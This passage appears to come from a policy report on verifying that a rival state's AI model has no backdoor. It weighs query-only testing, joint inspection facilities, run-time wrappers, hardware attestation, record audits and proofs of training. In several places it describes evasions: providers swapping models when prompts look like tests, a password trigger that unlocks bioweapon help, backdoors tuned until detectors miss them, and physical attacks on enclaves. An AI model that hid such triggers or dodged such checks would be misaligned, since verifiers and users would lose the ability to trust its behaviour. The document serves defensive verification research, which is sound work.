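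The state should use a different model for some work. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models, so the US government has little reason to give a Chinese model its most sensitive tasks. Other states may have no strong model of their own, and American models are foreign to them too. They could give the same task to models from rival countries and investigate important disagreements, since the models' developers are unlikely to have planted the same backdoor.

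## Testing a model that the rival state keeps

A rival state can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let nobody download them, as Google does with Gemini. The verifying state then depends on the rival for every kind of access. It could settle for querying the model, negotiate an inspection of the weights at a site that both states guard, or ask the rival to build an agreed defense (a wrapper) into the system it deploys.

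| | Queries only | Joint facility | Agreed wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who computes | The rival runs the model; the verifying state prepares inputs and combines answers | The verifying state's computers, under the rival's guard | The rival |
| Methods that can run | Smoothing, random-query correction, cleaning of inputs; distillation if the rival allows enough queries | All of these, plus pruning, retraining and anomaly detection | Smoothing, random-query correction, run-time detectors |
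| What the rival learns | Every prompt | Possibly which tests ran | How the wrapper works |
| What the verifying state learns | The answers | A short result | A signed record of the software in use |
| What the result shows | How the server answered these queries | Properties of the copy in the facility | That the wrapper ran, if the hardware is trustworthy |

### Sending queries to the rival's servers

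The least access a rival state can offer is to let testers query its model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that it is not enough for a rigorous one. The two views are compatible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny. The 2022 black-box theorem largely settles the question for backdoors, because it shows that an attacker can hide one from anyone who only sends queries.

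The verifying state can still try to neutralize a backdoor it cannot find, by using smoothing or random-query correction and combining the model's answers on its own computers. But the guarantees for these methods hold only if the model is a fixed function, and nobody outside the rival state can confirm that it is.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists, as an advantage of black-box audits, results that accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the host treats auditors like other users. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how a dishonest provider could send prompts that resemble known tests to the advertised model and all others to a different one. They also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed copy, but accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. Similar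 classifiers had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time.

Such substitutions happen even without hostile intent. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the tested services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights. A state testing a closed model does not have the reference weights that those auditors used.

A rival that runs the server does not need a backdoor in the weights, because ordinary software can detect the trigger and send that request to a different model. Smoothing, pruning and every other method in the table would not address this, since they target the original model rather than the software that routes requests.

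### Examining the weights in a joint facility

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both states help secure. The verifying state supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The rival controls everything around them. It monitors all communication lines, supervises the operators, checks that nobody leaves with a storage device, and may enclose the site in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. A lot of data can enter, but only a small, agreed amount can leave.

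The limit on output protects the weights very well. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a trillion bytes. A 1,000-character report holds about 1,000 bytes, so smuggling out the whole model at one report a day would take about a billion days. Smaller secrets are harder to protect, because a few sentences could describe a valuable training technique.

Inspection does not take many computers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of NVIDIA's B200 processor as 183 gigabytes, so one server with eight of them could hold a trillion-parameter model. That server could also run functional attribution if it loaded the altered copies one at a time. Distillation takes much more computing power. Training a student with $1.5\times10^{25}$ operations, the earlier estimate for replacing a model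 trained with $10^{26}$, would occupy 10,000 processors for about 17 days, assuming each performs $10^{15}$ useful operations per second.

The limit on output makes it hard to follow up a suspicious finding. Trigger searches and anomaly detectors produce prompts that somebody has to interpret. Because clean models can develop accidental backdoors, a verdict of "suspicious" alone would prove little. Baker and colleagues suggest either fixed tests or repeated testing by people or AI agents, and warn that human testers make confidentiality harder to protect. The operators could erase an AI agent after it had investigated a finding, but both states would have to trust the agent, which could also have a backdoor.

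An international body could run the tests instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let a technical body require tests of declared models. Governments might learn which tests it ran and receive a summary of the results, but they could not access one another's models without the owner's permission. The draft cites the sharing of missile telemetry under the START I arms treaty as a precedent.

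No such facility exists for rival states yet. Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar "mutually verified data center" in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They judged that states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centers, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

### Protection without evidence

Suppose an agreement forbids deployed models from helping anyone design biological weapons, and the rival's model refuses such requests unless the prompt contains a password. In the joint facility, the verifying state plants and removes several dummy backdoors in a copy of the model, and the password stops working on that copy. The verifying state never had the password, so it does not know that this has happened and cannot show that the original model broke the agreement. The rival still has the original and can keep using it.

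Neutralization therefore protects only the people who use the treated copy. That may be enough if the verifying state wants to use the rival's model itself, but treating a copy achieves nothing if the state is worried about what the rival does with the model.

Comparing the original with the treated copy would rarely supply the missing evidence. Every treatment changes some answers, and the verifying state cannot test the model with a password it does not know. If the treatment removes a backdoor, the rival that planted it faces no penalty and has little reason not to try again.

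The lack of evidence does have a diplomatic advantage. Detection leads to accusations, and the accused state can always call a suspicious result an accident of training. If every deployed model must undergo the same treatment, the verifying state doesn't have to accuse anyone or reveal what it suspects or how it came to suspect it, and the rival can accept the rule without admitting anything. In return, the verifying state would presumably have to treat its own models and accept the same loss of accuracy and inspections.

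States could also enforce such a rule without finding a backdoor. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate with verification as a violation. It could likewise define running an untreated model as a violation, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Inspectors have a better chance of establishing what software a server is running than of proving that a model has a backdoor, which they may never be able to do.

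### Building the treatment into the deployed system

Such a rule affects what the rival runs only if the treatment is part of the deployed system. If the treatment changes the weights, as pruning and dummy backdoors do, the rival has to deploy the changed weights. If it works at run time, the rival has to run a wrapper, a program that receives each request, queries the model as often as the method requires and releases only the combined answer. The wrapper could also include a detector that monitors the model's activations.

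A wrapper can provide the fixed function that smoothing and random queries need. It would send every query to the same weights, keep no memory of earlier queries and block the model's other connections. The rival would know exactly how the wrapper works and could test a backdoor against it in advance. The theorems for smoothing and random queries still hold in that case. Detectors have no such guarantee, so a rival could keep adjusting its backdoor until the detector stopped flagging it.

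#### The cost of 100 queries per answer

The table assumes a service that handles a million requests a day, each with a 1,000-token prompt, and a method that needs 100 queries for every corrected answer. It uses the DeepSeek V4 Pro prices from the previous section and ignores the small cost of combining the answers.

| What the service runs | Cost per day, 1,000-token answers | Cost per day, one-token answers |
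|---|---|---|
| One query per request | \$5,200 | \$1,700 |
| 100 queries for a random 1% of requests, one for the rest | \$10,400 | \$3,500 |
| 100 queries for every request | \$522,000 | \$174,000 |

Smoothing and random-query correction suit short answers such as yes or no, so the right-hand column is more realistic. Correcting every answer would raise the yearly bill from about \$640,000 to \$64 million. The service would have to process about 1,160 queries per second instead of 12, but users would not have to wait much longer because the queries can run in parallel.

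That might be acceptable for screening tax returns or visa applications, where a single manipulated decision can do a lot of harm. It would be hard to justify for a general chatbot, even if the methods worked there. Correcting a random 1% of requests only doubles the cost, but it leaves 99% of triggered requests uncorrected, so it is better suited to measuring how often the model is wrong.

One hundred queries may also be too few. For the quadratic modulo 101, each line takes three queries, so 100 queries are enough for 33 lines. If the model is wrong on one input in nine, the most the method tolerates, the corrected answer to a request can still be wrong up to 2.3% of the time, or 23,000 times a day. The risk is negligible if the model is wrong on only 1% of inputs.

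The rival also has a stake in where the correction takes place, because the verifying state could use the model's answers as training data. If the verifying state sent the 100 queries itself and received 1,000-token answers, it would collect 100 billion tokens a day. Within 17 days it would have 1.7 trillion, as many as Apertus's developers used for distillation. Noisy copies of the same prompt would produce many near-duplicates, but answers to varied random prompts could be good training data. A wrapper on the rival's servers avoids this because the individual answers never leave.

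### Confirming which model and wrapper are running

A hash commitment ties the tests to one model. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one weight changes the hash. The rival publishes the hash of its weights before testing begins. The joint facility checks that the weights it receives match, and the servers that answer users must later show the same hash. The rival has to commit to the exact version it deploys, because a compressed copy has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically.

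Publishing a hash does not prove that a server uses the matching file. Hardware attestation is meant to provide that proof. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected environment in which the processor encrypts the data it is working on so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an outsider can check what an enclave is running:

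1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and publishes a certificate that vouches for the chip's signatures.
2. As the software loads, each layer records the hash of the next one before starting it.
3. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number that the outsider has just sent, which shows that the report is new.
4. The outsider compares the hashes with the expected ones, which anyone can work out by building the same software from its public source code.
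5. The outsider sends confidential data only if every hash matches.

Trask and colleagues used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without showing the testers the weights or Google the test prompts. The testers were AVERI, a research institute that works on AI verification, and Singapore's AI safety institute. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The enclave held both the weights and the prompts, and ran on a single NVIDIA H100 processor in Google's cloud. A 2024 pilot of the same approach had used the small, old model GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

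The new test is the closest anyone has publicly come to examining a closed model this way, but it required a lot of trust in Google. Google's system used proprietary components, so the testers could not inspect or restrict all of the code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact builds of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. A friendly auditor may find this good enough, but a state testing a rival's model this way would have to rely on the rival to vouch for itself.

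The rival's physical control of the machines is a more serious problem. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one enclave technology, explains that the design's security depends on whoever hosts the hardware not physically attacking the chip. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025 that extracted secrets from enclaves with a device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Closely guarding a data center makes such attacks harder, but here the rival owns the data center and employs the guards, so the verifying state would need its own cameras, seals and inspections around the machines.

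Attestation also fails if the manufacturer helps the host to cheat. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are American companies, so China has reason to distrust their chips, and the United States has as much reason to distrust Huawei's. Even an honest manufacturer makes mistakes. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind, according to Baker and colleagues. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 processors would cost \$120 billion.

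The signatures are another uncertainty. AMD's attestation reports use ECDSA P-384, which is not a post-quantum standard, so the assurance Anthropic and OpenAI gave in December 2026 does not cover these signatures.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, found that enclaves slowed well-configured language models by 1% to 3% on servers with up to eight processors. Standard software without their adjustments slowed by 30% to 40%. They did not test whether the protection holds.

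*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing deployed models. It estimated that attested inference was two to three years away, mainly because major providers had not built it into their products. It put cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer at five to ten years away. Against a state that runs its own servers, it rated 17 of the mechanisms inadequate and the other three, including attestation, only partly effective.

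#### Checking records after the fact

A verifying state could instead check a sample of past answers. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider publishes a hash of its model, commits to a record of each answer and faces random audits. The records take up about one kilobyte per token, or one terabyte for a million 1,000-token answers. In the paper's analysis, honesty is the best strategy for a provider that would cheat to save money, but a rival state planning sabotage has other motives.

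*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design that does not require both states to trust the same chip. Devices on every cable between the data center and the outside world compute hashes of all the data that passes. The verifying state receives only the hashes, and an optical splitter lets the rival confirm that nothing else is leaving. The verifying state later selects records at random, and the rival must supply the original data to a secure cluster for checking. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

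That works well against a rival that cheats often, but an attacker may need a backdoor only once. If the rival bypasses the wrapper for one request in a million, 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. Detection is much more likely if the verifying state's own officials sent the request, because they can ask for a check of any answer that did harm. Replaying a large model's computation exactly is difficult, so small differences would not prove cheating. The device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

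### Proof of honest training

A developer could also try to prove that it trained the model honestly and so could not have planted certain backdoors. Alam and Saalmann describe two ways to do this. In one, an honest party supplies the random numbers, and the developer produces a zk-SNARK showing that it followed the agreed training procedure. In the other, the developer and a client with private data train the model together using secure two-party computation, which hides the client's data and prevents the developer from departing from the procedure. The zk-SNARK version would block the attack on random Fourier features, because in that attack the developer tampers only with the random numbers.

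Proving training updates takes too much computation to be practical for large models. *zkDL* (2023) needed just under a second to prove one update of a network with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving one update of a trillion-parameter model would take about a day, and proving 100,000 updates would take about 300 years, although many machines could work on different updates in parallel. Each update would actually take longer, because zkDL used only 64 examples per update. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites another system that took about 15 minutes per update for a small image network.

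Liang and colleagues therefore prove something easier, which is a model's score on a set of test texts. The developer commits to its weights, an auditor then chooses the texts, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them without revealing the weights. For the parts of the computation they measured, proving took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking the proof took less than half a second. Such a proof could confirm that a hidden model is accurate or usually refuses dangerous requests. It has the same weakness against a backdoor as the IRS's accuracy test, because the auditor's texts will almost certainly not contain the trigger.

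*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random selection of updates to check them. This made training a 2-billion-parameter model take at most 19% longer. But a developer may need only one dishonest update to write a backdoor into the weights, and a system that replays 1% of updates will probably miss it. The fast version also assumes that the developer cannot alter or imitate a scrambled program running on the developer's own computers, which is a strong assumption when the developer is a state.

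Training inside secure enclaves would also add far less overhead than a full cryptographic proof. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% on eight processors. The verifying state would again have to trust the chips and whoever guards them.

None of these methods can detect poisoned data. A proof can show that the developer ran the agreed algorithm on the committed data, but the algorithm will still learn a backdoor if that data contains poisoned examples. Alam and Saalmann explain that cryptography can force a party to follow a protocol but not to supply honest inputs.

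An auditor could search the data for poison. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights and auditors later request calculations on them. Liu and Sharma's records can show whether training used a particular example. In both cases the auditor has to know what to look for, and could easily miss a few hundred ordinary-looking documents among trillions of words.

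Proof of training would still stop the attacker from using its best methods, which are choosing the random numbers and editing the weights directly. With enough examples of the trigger, the verifying state could then use Kaneko's theorem to reconstruct the trigger rule in the joint facility, but only if the rule entered training solely through the labels of poisoned examples. A developer also chooses the training inputs, so the rule could enter through them too.
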